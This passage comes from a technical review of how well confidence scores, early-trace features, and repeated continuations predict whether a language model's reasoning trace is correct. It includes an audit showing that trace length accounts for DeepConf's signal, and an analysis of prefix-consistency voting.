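Sixteen traces for one problem are not independent evidence, because they share its difficulty and its traps. Mallappa, Bulut and Althoubi all account for this with a bootstrap over problems. They repeatedly draw a new set of problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the result each time. The middle 95% of these results forms the 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual traces instead would usually make the interval too narrow.

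The weighting used to average over questions should also be stated. For token confidence averaged over complete traces, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues report 0.615 if each question counts equally and 0.584 if each pair does. Weighting pairs equally favors questions with a balanced mix of outcomes, because they supply more pairs.

### The DeepConf score

DeepConf is the best-known method that selects traces by token confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the confidence at token i as

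Cᵢ = −(1/k) × [log Pᵢ(1) + log Pᵢ(2) + … + log Pᵢ(k)]

where Pᵢ(1) to Pᵢ(k) are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. They use k = 20. It may seem odd that this number is higher when the model is surer, but the unlikely candidates are what drive it. With k = 3 and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the confidence is 3.08, mostly because of the two very small probabilities. With 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 it is 1.11.

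Single tokens fluctuate a lot, so Fu and colleagues average the confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. They call this average the group confidence. The trace's score is its lowest group confidence:

lowest group confidence = minimum over all windows of the average Cᵢ in the window

The idea is that a trace is only as good as its weakest stretch, and an average over the whole trace could hide a local breakdown. The software can also use the score during generation, stopping a trace as soon as the current window falls below a threshold. Fu and colleagues report that this saves many tokens at similar or better accuracy in most of their tests.

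### The audit

Mallappa examined this score with tools from signal processing, treating a trace's confidence values like an audio signal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, wrote 16 traces for each of 500 problems (200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school word problems from GSM8K). Mallappa left traces that hit the 8,192-token limit out of the AUROCs because they gave no answer. Including them would have made length look even better as a predictor, because they are the longest traces and automatically count as wrong.

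| Benchmark | Problems with both outcomes | Lowest group confidence | Length alone | Lowest group confidence, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31 | 0.585 | 0.715 | 0.486 (0.372 to 0.607) |
| GSM8K | 96 | 0.625 | 0.636 | 0.520 (0.463 to 0.575) |

All AUROCs are computed within problems, and brackets show 95% intervals. Ranking traces from shortest to longest beat DeepConf's score by 0.130 [0.019, 0.257] on MATH500 and tied with it on GSM8K. After controlling for length, DeepConf's score was at chance on both benchmarks, though the MATH500 interval is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. Mean confidence over the trace showed the same pattern.

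On MATH500, changing the window to a smoothed average that gave most weight to the last few hundred tokens raised the score's AUROC from 0.585 to 0.684, but length alone still had a higher AUROC. On GSM8K, no filter beat DeepConf's own setting.

These tests used complete traces, so they do not directly measure how well confidence at a fixed point midway separates good traces from bad. They are relevant to DeepConf's stopping rule because it checks every window as the trace grows, instead of checking at one fixed point, so a longer trace has more chances to include a low-confidence window. In Mallappa's simulation of early stopping, confidence rules did no better than sampling fewer traces.

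### Why the minimum falls as a trace gets longer

A long trace contains more windows than a short one, so its lowest group confidence will tend to be lower even if confidence values have the same distribution in both. For example, with independent draws from a normal distribution, the minimum of two averages 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the minimum of ten averages 1.54 below.

How far the minimum falls as a trace grows depends on how quickly confidence varies. If the confidence values were independent from one token to the next, averaging 2,048 of them would divide their standard deviation by √2048, or about 45. The window averages would then be nearly equal, and adding more would hardly lower the minimum. But if confidence drifts slowly, so that hundreds of neighbouring tokens are high or low together, averaging removes much less of the variation, and the minimum keeps falling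 as the trace grows.

To check which case applies, Mallappa computed the power spectrum of the confidence signal, which shows how much of the signal's variation is slow and how much is fast. Most of the variation was slow. Power fell with frequency f roughly as 1/f^0.75, close to the 1/f pattern of signals that stay correlated over long stretches.

The next test compared each trace with itself, which rules out differences between traces. For traces of at least 6,144 tokens, Mallappa computed the lowest group confidence of the first 2,048 tokens and then extended the prefix to 6,144. The score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. That alone doesn't show why it fell, since the model might really become less sure in the later part of a trace. So Mallappa repeated the calculation on two kinds of altered signal:

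- Shuffling puts the confidence values of a trace in random order. The values stay the same but the slow drift disappears, and the fall shrank to 0.15.
- Phase randomisation treats the signal as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave, and moves its peaks to random positions. The drift remains, but any event at a particular place in the trace disappears. The fall was 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K.

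The slow drift alone can produce a fall at least as large as the real one, so the real fall can be explained without a breakdown in the reasoning.

This explanation fits MATH500 better than GSM8K. Among correct MATH500 traces, the lowest group confidence had a rank correlation of −0.50 with length, compared with −0.08 for mean confidence, so taking the minimum created most of the dependence. On GSM8K, mean confidence was also lower in longer traces, with a correlation of −0.50. Of the answered GSM8K traces, 75% were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so they contained only one window and their lowest group confidence was just their mean. Something other than the minimum must therefore link confidence to length on GSM8K. Words such as "Wait" may partly explain this link, because confidence dropped sharply at these words and took about 50 tokens to recover. The dip had the same shape in correct and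 incorrect traces, but incorrect traces contained more of these words per thousand tokens.

### A weak signal that length does not explain

The spectra of correct and incorrect traces were almost the same, with two small differences that appeared on both benchmarks. Incorrect traces had relatively more of the fastest variation, which rises and falls every two or three tokens. Correct traces had more variation with a period of about 18 tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence or one step of an equation. Mallappa suggests that correct traces may proceed in a steadier rhythm, but did not test this.

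Some of this information remained after Mallappa removed the effect of length. A score based only on the fastest variation had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K, although the GSM8K interval, 0.494 to 0.599, includes chance. A trained combination of eight frequency bands reached 0.601 on GSM8K, with an interval of 0.543 to 0.657, but only 0.509 on MATH500, where each round of training used about 25 problems. On both benchmarks, combining the fast-variation score with length did no better than length alone.

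On MATH500, even a score that always picked a correct trace when there was one would have gained only one problem out of 200. The majority vote was already right on 92.0% of the problems, and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%. GSM8K left more room for improvement, with the majority vote right on 91.0% and at least one trace right on 98.0%, but no score gave consistent gains there either.

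### Larger models and harder problems

The audit covers one small model at one sampling temperature, and only 31 and 96 problems had both outcomes. Fu and colleagues tested models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, mostly on much harder contest problems. Mallappa accepts that length and correctness may be related differently for those models and problems, and doesn't claim that DeepConf fails on them.

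Some of the evidence for DeepConf is open to the objections above. Fu and colleagues plot the confidence of correct and incorrect traces from 30 contest problems together, and pooling the problems would separate the two groups somewhat even if confidence measured only difficulty. Difficulty can't explain DeepConf's gains in voting accuracy, because each vote is among traces for the same problem. But a preference for shorter traces might explain them, since Hassid and colleagues found a strong length effect on three of the same contests.

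Results from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues suggest that whether confidence separates good traces from bad on the same question depends on the model. On AIME and GPQA-Diamond, average token confidence over complete traces had an AUROC of 0.672 for Qwen3-8B and 0.644 for Qwen3-32B, but only 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B. So confidence separates traces in some larger models, but size alone doesn't determine how well. These figures don't control for trace length, which accounted for all of the separation that the test could detect on Mallappa's small model.

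## Where correct and incorrect traces come apart

Even a good score for complete traces would not show when correct and incorrect traces begin to differ. Some studies find the difference mainly in the last part of the trace, and others find it within the first few hundred tokens. These studies rarely measure the same thing, and most either don't compare correct and incorrect traces of the same problem or don't correct for trace length.

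### Confidence near the end

Most of the evidence that correct and incorrect traces separate late comes from measures of confidence. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, the small DeepSeek model from Mallappa's audit wrote 128 traces for each of 3,600 questions. The questions came in equal parts from GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems) and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. A small neural network learned to predict from token confidence alone whether a trace was correct. The test used 300 questions per benchmark that were not in the network's training data. As mentioned earlier, its predictions from 64-token windows were generally better toward the end of a trace.

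Part of this pattern could arise because windows far from the end leave out short traces. A window 1,500 tokens before the end exists only in traces at least that long. A second comparison largely avoids this problem by giving the network the same number of tokens from either the start or the end of the same traces. The last tokens still generally gave better predictions, so their advantage looks real for this model. But it may not help anyone choose between two traces for the same question, because the AUROC pools all the test questions of a benchmark and is not corrected for length.

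Weighting each trace's vote by the network's score improved accuracy only slightly over a plain majority vote, by about two questions out of 300 on GSM8K and MMLU and about one on MATH.

The results were different on ReClor, a benchmark of logical reading questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the network was only modestly better than chance, no matter how much of the ending it was given. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the network did much better, and giving it more of the ending hardly helped.

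*From Stories to Features* describes the sharpest late change, Qwen3-8B's shift toward confidence in correct traces. The researchers measured uncertainty using a direction in the model's activations, which they computed by taking the average activation over stories that express uncertainty and subtracting the average over matched stories that express certainty. The cosine between this direction and the activation at a given token indicates how uncertain the model is at that point.

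Incorrect traces showed no such shift. But each question had only one trace, so correct and incorrect traces could not be compared on the same question, and 63 of the 127 incorrect traces never finished. An unfinished trace ends wherever the model stopped, so there is no reason to expect its last stretch to contain the settling down that comes before an answer. So about half of the incorrect traces could lack the shift for a reason that has little to do with being wrong. Repeating the analysis on finished traces alone would show how much this matters.

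Confidence can also rise similarly in correct and incorrect finished traces. The matching curves in *The Cost of Reasoning* come from Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, with traces averaging only about 170 tokens. At each token of the reasoning, the researchers computed how much the probability of the eventual answer had risen from its value before the reasoning. Because the curves show only increases, they don't indicate whether correct traces started at a higher probability. The measure also requires the eventual answer, which isn't available while the model is still writing. The neural network instead read confidence in every token of the ending, including hesitations and checks.

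A second experiment suggests why this probability only weakly predicts correctness. It used 3,900 traces in which the reasoning mentioned the answer before the model gave it. The traces came from OK-VQA, a set of image questions that need outside knowledge. The rank correlation between the answer's probability and its correctness was 0.115. Masking every mention of the answer in the reasoning raised the correlation to 0.378, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.161. Once a model has written "ceramic" a few times, the probability that it will answer "ceramic" seems to depend largely on that text. But repetition of the exact answer can't be the whole explanation, because the same masking barely changed the correlation on MathVista (0.043 to 0.055).

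### How much the opening settles

A mistake can come early in a trace even when the signal of it appears late. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the final answer depends on the start of a trace. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and had the model answer from that step alone. They sampled 64 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for each of 60 AIME problems and kept the 38 problems with both correct and incorrect traces. When the answer after the first step was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

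Some of this gap probably reflects difficulty, since wrong first answers are more common on hard problems. But when Liao and colleagues divided the problems into three bands by success rate, the gap was still 43% in the hardest band and 33% in the easiest. This only partly substitutes for comparing traces within a problem, because the bands are wide. The hardest band can include a problem that the model solves 2% of the time and another that it solves 30% of the time.

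The result also concerns how far the first step has settled the outcome. It doesn't show how much a score could detect, because recognizing that the answer after the first step is wrong requires knowing the reference answer. The first step can also be long enough to contain a complete attempt at the problem. In a set of 53 faulty first steps that Liao and colleagues collected for a later test, the average length was 1,355 tokens and the longest was 3,928.

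A stronger test is to change the start of a trace. Liao and colleagues took the written conclusion of a correct trace, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared.

| Model | Final accuracy, correct start | Final accuracy, number changed |
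|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The two versions are nearly identical except for that number, so neither difficulty nor length can explain the drop. But the altered text reads like a finished solution with a wrong result, and a model may be less likely to recognize that error than an ordinary early mistake.

These numbers seem to conflict with the experiment by Zhou, Rong and Lin, in which a model nearly always recovered from a false claim about the answer. A likely reason for the difference is that their model had already reached the correct answer earlier in the same trace. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, the only worked solution in the trace contained the error, so the model had to notice it and derive the number again.

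The 53 faulty first steps are closer to natural errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote them for contest problems, and Liao and colleagues kept only steps from which two DeepSeek models had failed to recover. They then made eight open models continue from these steps. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with starting from the question alone. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost no accuracy. Because a model starting from the question can also begin badly, these losses understate the difference between a good first step and a bad one. Still, a model may be able to recover from an early error even if another model usually fails to.

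### What a score can read early

If the opening of a trace partly determines the outcome, a score might detect this without the reference answer. The highest early values come from Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*. They treated a model's activations at successive tokens as points on a path and described the path with seven features, including its average position, spread and speed. They then used logistic regression to predict the outcome from these features. Three Qwen2.5 models each wrote three traces for each of 86 MATH500 questions, half from the easiest level and half from the hardest.

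| Model size | AUROC after 64 tokens | AUROC after 20% of the trace | AUROC, full trace | AUROC of the easy/hard label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The last column is for a score that is 1 for every easy question and 0 for every hard one, and it follows from the accuracies that Masoomi and colleagues report. The 7-billion-parameter model was correct in 96.1% of its attempts at easy questions and 48.1% of its attempts at hard ones. About 67% of its correct traces therefore came from easy questions, compared with 7% of its incorrect traces. This gives the score an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.67 − 0.07)/2 = 0.80.

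For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this crude label predicts outcomes better than the path features at both early points. For the other two models the features predict better, but questions within each half also differ in difficulty, which could explain the features' advantage. One of the seven features is the activation at the first generated token, which depends mostly on the question. In a separate test, the number of dimensions that the path occupied after 20% of the trace separated easy from hard questions with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95.

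With three traces per question, most questions had traces that were all correct or all incorrect, so Masoomi and colleagues treat their within-question values as only descriptive. Bulut's probe did no better than chance within problems, which is a good reason not to assume an early signal exists there, although one still could.

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces for the same problem. They divided traces into passages that begin with common three-word openings, such as "wait let me" or "so the answer". They then clustered these openings by meaning into seven kinds of reasoning move, including backtracking, hypothesising and inferring. Using only the order of the moves and none of the text, they trained a small transformer to score correct traces above incorrect ones for the same problem. They tested it on traces from 12 models across six benchmarks.

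| What the score uses | Within-problem AUROC, six benchmarks | Within-problem AUROC, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the first 10% of the trace | 0.605 | 0.645 |
| Moves in the first 50% | 0.664 | 0.740 |
| Moves in the full trace | 0.701 | 0.801 |
| Length of the full trace | 0.551 | 0.500 |
| The model's own verdict on its full trace | 0.512 | 0.501 |

The last row shows the results of prompting each model to read its own reasoning and predict whether the answer was correct. The models predicted "correct" about equally often for correct and incorrect traces. On partial traces, their predictions were also close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56 across benchmarks.

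The traces for each problem appear to come from different models, so the rise from 0.605 to 0.701 is not good evidence for a weak early signal that strengthens over the trace. Suppose one model solves a problem 80% of the time and another solves it 40% of the time, and we compare one trace from each. The chance that only the stronger model is right is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance that only the weaker one is right is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A score based only on which model is stronger would rank the correct trace higher in 0.48/0.56, or 86%, of the pairs with exactly one correct trace. The effect would be smaller with 12 models of more similar ability.

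Recognising the model is possible. Lee and colleagues trained another classifier to identify which model wrote a trace, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.987, although it also used the wording of the openings. Mixing models could also explain why length predicted correctness so poorly here. If a wordy model is usually right and a terse one is usually wrong, pooling their traces would hide any tendency for each model's shorter traces to be correct. The missing test is to score many traces from a single model, cut at fixed token counts, and compare the results with those from length.

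Liao and colleagues tested early scoring on traces from one model at a time. For each question, they sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens each and scored them with a process reward model. They continued only the 16 highest-scoring openings and took a majority vote. Compared with completing all 64 traces, this method used 28% or 29% as many tokens and changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by −0.1 to +1.1 percentage points across four models.

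That saving doesn't show that the scores were informative, because completing 16 random traces would take only 25% of the compute needed for 64. A majority vote may also change little between 16 and 64 traces. A test with a 32-billion-parameter model provides better evidence. In that test, selecting traces based on openings longer than 512 tokens consistently beat ordinary sampling. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, perhaps because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

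A preference for shorter traces might explain this advantage, as it might DeepConf's voting gains, and the reported token counts don't rule it out. For all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the reported count equals, to the nearest thousand, a quarter of the full token count plus the tokens in the 48 discarded openings. This suggests that the counts were calculated as if the selected traces were of average length.

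### How an early error can surface late

The early and late findings are compatible, though some may not hold up. The best-supported finding is that the content of the opening matters, because changing one number lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in both models. The order of reasoning moves still separates correct from incorrect traces when the comparison is made within the same problem, but this still needs to be tested on a single model. The findings on the late rise in confidence and the early path features lack this within-problem comparison.

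Both groups could be right. Suppose version A of the counting problem opens by counting 34 multiples of 3 instead of 33 and is otherwise unchanged, so it reaches 34 + 20 − 6 = 48. The prefix value probably drops at line 1, but token confidence may stay high through line 5 because each later line follows smoothly from the ones before it. The model then checks its result by counting the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5. It gets 53, which makes a total of 101 when there are only 100 numbers, and token confidence falls for the first time. If the model then rejects the check and keeps 48, the trace ends with the wrong answer. An experiment on first steps would place the separation at line 1, while a study of token confidence would place it in the last few lines.

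Backtracking often doesn't go back far enough to fix such an early error, so a trace can show apparent doubt many times and still carry the mistake to the end. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 1,294 backtracking moves in traces on graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model rechecked only a single calculation or claim in 85.4% of them, reopened part of the problem in 12.8%, and abandoned its approach in 1.6%.

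Problem difficulty also affects which signs are useful. Lee and colleagues grouped the seven moves into committal ones, which push the argument forward, and reflective ones, which question it or try alternatives. On problems that more than two-thirds of the models solved, committal moves exceeded reflective ones by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces and by only 7.5 in incorrect traces. This margin predicted whether a trace was correct with an AUROC of 0.76. On problems that fewer than a third of the models solved, the margin was 30.4 points in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect traces, and the AUROC was 0.48.

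The pattern was different on the hard problems, where incorrect traces leaned toward drawing conclusions while correct ones kept trying out hypotheses. The difference grew steadily along the trace and reached 6.6 percentage points by the end. These figures combine traces from different problems and models, so they may exaggerate how well a score could tell correct traces from incorrect ones for one model on one problem. But they suggest that a rule tuned on easy problems, such as dropping the traces that hesitate most, could discard good traces on hard ones.

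## Completing a partial trace several times to estimate its value

A researcher can estimate a prefix's value directly by having the model finish it several times and taking the share of correct endings, as Subhnil and colleagues did. This requires no theory about what signs such as confidence or hesitation mean. The estimate is right on average as long as the continuations use the same model and settings as the original trace. STOP, a method that abandons unpromising traces, uses such estimates as labels, and VinePPO, a training method, uses them to assign credit to individual steps.

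### How many continuations it takes

If the prefix value is p, the estimate from K continuations has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/K)

If a partial trace has a 0.5 probability of leading to a correct answer, the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.125 with 16 continuations and about 0.09 with 32. An estimate of 0.5 from 32 continuations is therefore compatible, within two standard errors, with any true value from about 0.32 to 0.68.

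Comparing two prefixes is harder because both estimates contain errors. Suppose one prefix is worth 0.55 and the other 0.45. With K continuations of each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.2475/K). At about 200 continuations of each, this falls to 0.05, half the true difference. Even then, the measured difference will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 400 continuations of each.

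A few continuations per prefix are enough to estimate an average over many prefixes, because the errors mostly cancel, but they exaggerate how much prefix values vary. In the earlier example with halfway values of 0.45 and 0.55, the true variance of the values is 0.0025, or 1% of the outcome's variance. With 16 continuations per prefix, sampling noise adds about 0.0155, so the uncorrected estimates would suggest that the first half accounts for about 7% of the outcome's variance. Subtracting the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) from the variance of the estimates removes this bias, where p̂ is the estimate for each prefix and K is the number of continuations per prefix.

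### What it costs

Take a trace of 10,000 tokens, and assume that each continuation is about as long as the part it replaces.

| Where we cut the trace | Tokens, 1 continuation per cut | Tokens, 32 per cut | Tokens, 200 per cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,500 | 80,000 | 500,000 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% | 15,000 | 480,000 | 3 million |
| Every 10% | 45,000 | 1.44 million | 9 million |
| Every token | about 50 million | 1.6 billion | 10 billion |

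The 480,000 tokens in the second row are enough to generate 48 complete new traces, and an operator would usually do better to generate those and take a vote over their final answers. Estimating prefix values this way is therefore mainly useful for research.

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the setting in the last row, with 64 continuations at every token. Running this on 1,610 traces from seven small models took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs. The 210 AIME traces alone took 1,568 of those hours, even though continuations on those problems stopped at 4,096 tokens. Compute grows with the square of the trace length, so a trace of 20,000 tokens would need far more.

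Ko and colleagues looked for single tokens that make a trace fail. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3 while factoring 1,092, and most continuations from there reached a wrong answer. They flagged a token if the estimated value fell by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, which means a measured drop of at least 0.18.

Even this rule produces false alarms, because it tests so many tokens. If a trace's value stayed at exactly 0.5, the rule would still flag about one token in every 300. In a second experiment, Ko and colleagues took incorrect traces and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first flagged token. On MATH500, the success rate was 20 to 32 percentage points higher before the token for the three Llama models, but only 9 to 15 points higher for the three Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-4B. Since every flagged token had originally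 shown a drop of at least 18 points, part of the original drop in the second group must have been noise.

A trace can also recover from a real drop. Of the 358 traces with at least one flagged token, 32% still reached a correct answer. In one of them, Qwen3-4B's estimated value fell from 0.44 to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

Several methods try to get more from each continuation:

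- *Forking Fast* (2026) starts from the observation that the distribution of final answers tends to stay nearly flat for long stretches and then change sharply. It fits a statistical model to separate real changes from noise with fewer samples.
- *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) starts with a few continuations, groups the ones that reason alike, and samples more where the success rate is most uncertain.
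- *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) combines the estimate at one step with the estimate at the next. This keeps the estimate unbiased, since prefix value does not change on average from step to step. Its rule for combining them assumes roughly normal errors.

### When there is no answer key

An operator who doesn't know the right answer can still count how often each final answer comes up. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) samples 16 continuations per prefix and computes the entropy of their final answers. This entropy estimate tends to be too low because a small sample misses rare answers. With 16 continuations, it cannot exceed 4 bits, however many answers the model might give.

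Agreement among continuations is evidence of correctness only if the model repeats correct answers more reliably than wrong ones.

### Prefix consistency

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) found that this is usually the case. The method lets the model finish a trace, cuts it after 75% of its tokens, and regenerates the rest once. If the same answer comes back, it gets a full vote. If the answer changes, each of the two answers gets a smaller vote, one-eighth in the version the paper features most.

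Here is how this could work on the counting problem, where the correct answer is 47:

| Trace | Original answer | Regenerated answer | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 1 for 41 |
| 2 | 41 | 47 | 1/8 for each |
| 3 | 41 | 53 | 1/8 for each |
| 4 | 47 | 47 | 1 for 47 |
| 5 | 47 | 47 | 1 for 47 |

A majority vote over the original answers returns 41, by three to two. With the weights, 47 wins by 2.125 to 1.25.

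Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models on three mathematics contests and one science benchmark, FrontierScience-Olympiad. In all 20 combinations of model and test, the model reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones. The rates ranged from 45% to 96% for correct answers and from 14% to 62% for wrong ones.

They also computed the within-problem AUROC and compared it with the AUROC of scores based on the model's confidence in the complete trace. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the trace. The DeepConf variant in the table averages token confidence over the end of the trace. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Each number below is an average over the four benchmarks.

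| Model | Correct answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced | AUROC, prefix consistency | AUROC, DeepConf | AUROC, self-certainty | AUROC, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83% | 47% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 31% | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 69% | 46% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
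| Ministral3-14B | 71% | 27% | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. DeepConf won two with GPT-OSS-120B, and P(True) won three with Nemotron2-9B.

The scores in the confidence columns were computed from the whole trace, including the final answer, yet many were still close to chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones. For Ministral3-14B they were worse than chance, so the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers. Waiting until the end of a trace therefore does not by itself make confidence informative, which matters for explaining why midway confidence is such a poor guide.

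### How much of the signal comes from the prefix

It would be easy to read these AUROCs as showing that the first 75% of a trace says a lot about the outcome. But the score also uses the original answer, and a second answer to the same problem is informative even if it comes from an unrelated trace. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over four wrong answers. A completely new trace would reproduce a correct answer 60% of the time and a given wrong answer 10% of the time. With one regeneration, the AUROC is

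0.5 + (share of correct answers reproduced − share of wrong answers reproduced)/2

which here gives 0.75, although the two traces have no prefix in common.

An experiment with earlier cuts suggests that this effect is large. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, moving the cut from 75% to 25% of the trace raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78. With the earlier cut, the model reproduced 73% of correct answers, about the same as its 74% accuracy from scratch. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because reproduction rates leave out problems on which every trace was correct or every trace was wrong. So after an early cut, the second answer seems to act much like an ordinary extra vote.

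The prefix seems to matter on harder problems. GPT-OSS-120B was correct on about 34% of its attempts at the science benchmark, but when Iwase and colleagues cut its correct traces at the 75% point and had the model continue them, 66% ended correct again. Some of the difference may be because the prefix already contains the answer, since models often settle on one well before that point.

Length could also explain part of the result. A longer trace cut at 75% has more text left to regenerate, so its answer has more chances to change, and longer traces are more often wrong. The comparison did not include length alone as a score.

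### When it beats majority voting

Suppose there are only two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. Let π be the probability that a trace gives the correct answer, and let r_C and r_W be the chances of reproducing a correct and a wrong answer. When the two answers in a pair disagree, each gets the same small vote and they cancel. The correct answer is therefore ahead in the long run if the model gives it twice more often than it gives the wrong answer twice:

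π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W

Rearranging gives the condition that Iwase and colleagues prove:

π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

For GPT-OSS-120B on the science benchmark, reproduction rates averaged 66.0% for correct answers and 22.3% for wrong ones. For a problem with these rates, the threshold would be 0.223/0.883, or about 0.25. If the model solved the problem 40% of the time, 26% of pairs (0.4 × 0.66) would give the correct answer twice and 13% (0.6 × 0.223) would give the wrong one twice. Given enough traces, the weighted vote would select the correct answer, whereas majority voting would select the wrong one because the correct answer has less than half the votes.

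If the prefix contributes nothing, regenerating from it is the same as starting over, so r_C equals π, r_W equals 1 − π, and the threshold in the condition goes back to 0.5. With only two answers, prefix consistency can therefore beat majority voting in the long run only if regenerating from the prefix reproduces the correct answer more often, or the wrong one less often, than starting over would.

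When there are more than two answers, the correct answer has to come up twice as often as each wrong answer. This condition held for 36% to 100% of the problems with both correct and incorrect traces, depending on the model and benchmark.

### The token savings

Generating a trace and regenerating its ending takes about 1.25 times as many tokens as generating the trace alone, or up to 1.6 times as many for Ministral3-14B. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed to achieve 99% of the improvement that majority voting can make over a single trace. Prefix consistency needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting in the median combination and 21 times fewer in the best.

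These ratios depend heavily on the 99% target. In the best case, GPT-OSS-120B on the science benchmark, majority voting needed 107,000 tokens per problem to get 90% of the improvement and 2.5 million to get 99%. The extra tokens raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. At the 90% target, prefix consistency saved about half the tokens. In a few combinations it used more tokens than majority voting.

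Accuracy gains can also be small. With 5 million tokens per problem, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 53.7% to 54.5% on the science benchmark and from 80.7% to 81.4% on one of the mathematics contests. The method needs a complete trace that the operator can cut and continue, which rules out most proprietary models.

### Mistakes that come back

The main weakness is that a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct step. If the model miscounts the multiples of 3 at the start of a trace, as in the earlier example, most continuations will use the wrong number and end in 48 again. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 62% of its wrong answers on AIME 2025. When a model repeats its mistake this way, more regenerations would make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

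An answer key solves this problem, because wrong answers then count as failures even when the continuations agree. But the estimate applies only to the model that wrote the continuations. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* includes experiments in which a weaker model continues a stronger model's partial trace. The same partial trace can have a different value for each model, as with the faulty openings that Liao and colleagues collected.

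Sampling settings also affect the estimate. Ko and colleagues allowed original AIME traces up to 8,192 tokens but continuations only 4,096, so the estimate could be too low for a prefix that needed a long continuation.

### Re-reading a prefix is not the same as resuming it

As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache. To continue from an earlier point, most researchers give the model the prefix as a new prompt, and the software computes these results again. The new results should be mathematically the same, but the software adds the numbers in a different order and rounds them differently, which slightly changes the next-token probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model writes, and the texts diverge from there.

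Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested whether re-reading a partial trace changes how a model continues it. The test used 200 science questions and a 14-billion-parameter model that always picks the most likely token, so the continuations should have been identical. After re-reading the prefix, the model wrote a different continuation in 166 cases, and in 20 of those the answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes nearly cancelled, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point. With higher-precision arithmetic, all 200 continuations matched. Lorup also returned to the original precision and swapped the caches, which store the model's computations for the prefix, between the two versions. In every divergent case tested, the model wrote the continuation originally produced from the cache it was given.

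Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how re-reading the text instead of resuming the stored cache affects estimates of how much individual tokens matter. At points where a model was choosing between two likely tokens, he calculated the chosen token's credit as the success rate after that token minus the success rate after the alternative. He estimated each credit three times with the same random seeds, twice by resuming the cache and once by re-reading the text.

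In the main test, with four continuations per token choice, re-reading changed the credit's sign (positive, zero or negative) in 33.8% of the cases where at least one estimate was not zero. Resuming the cache a second time changed it in 15.1%. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and only 3.9% of the re-read estimates switched between positive and negative. Across six configurations, re-reading produced 14 to 28 percentage points more disagreement than identical repeats did.

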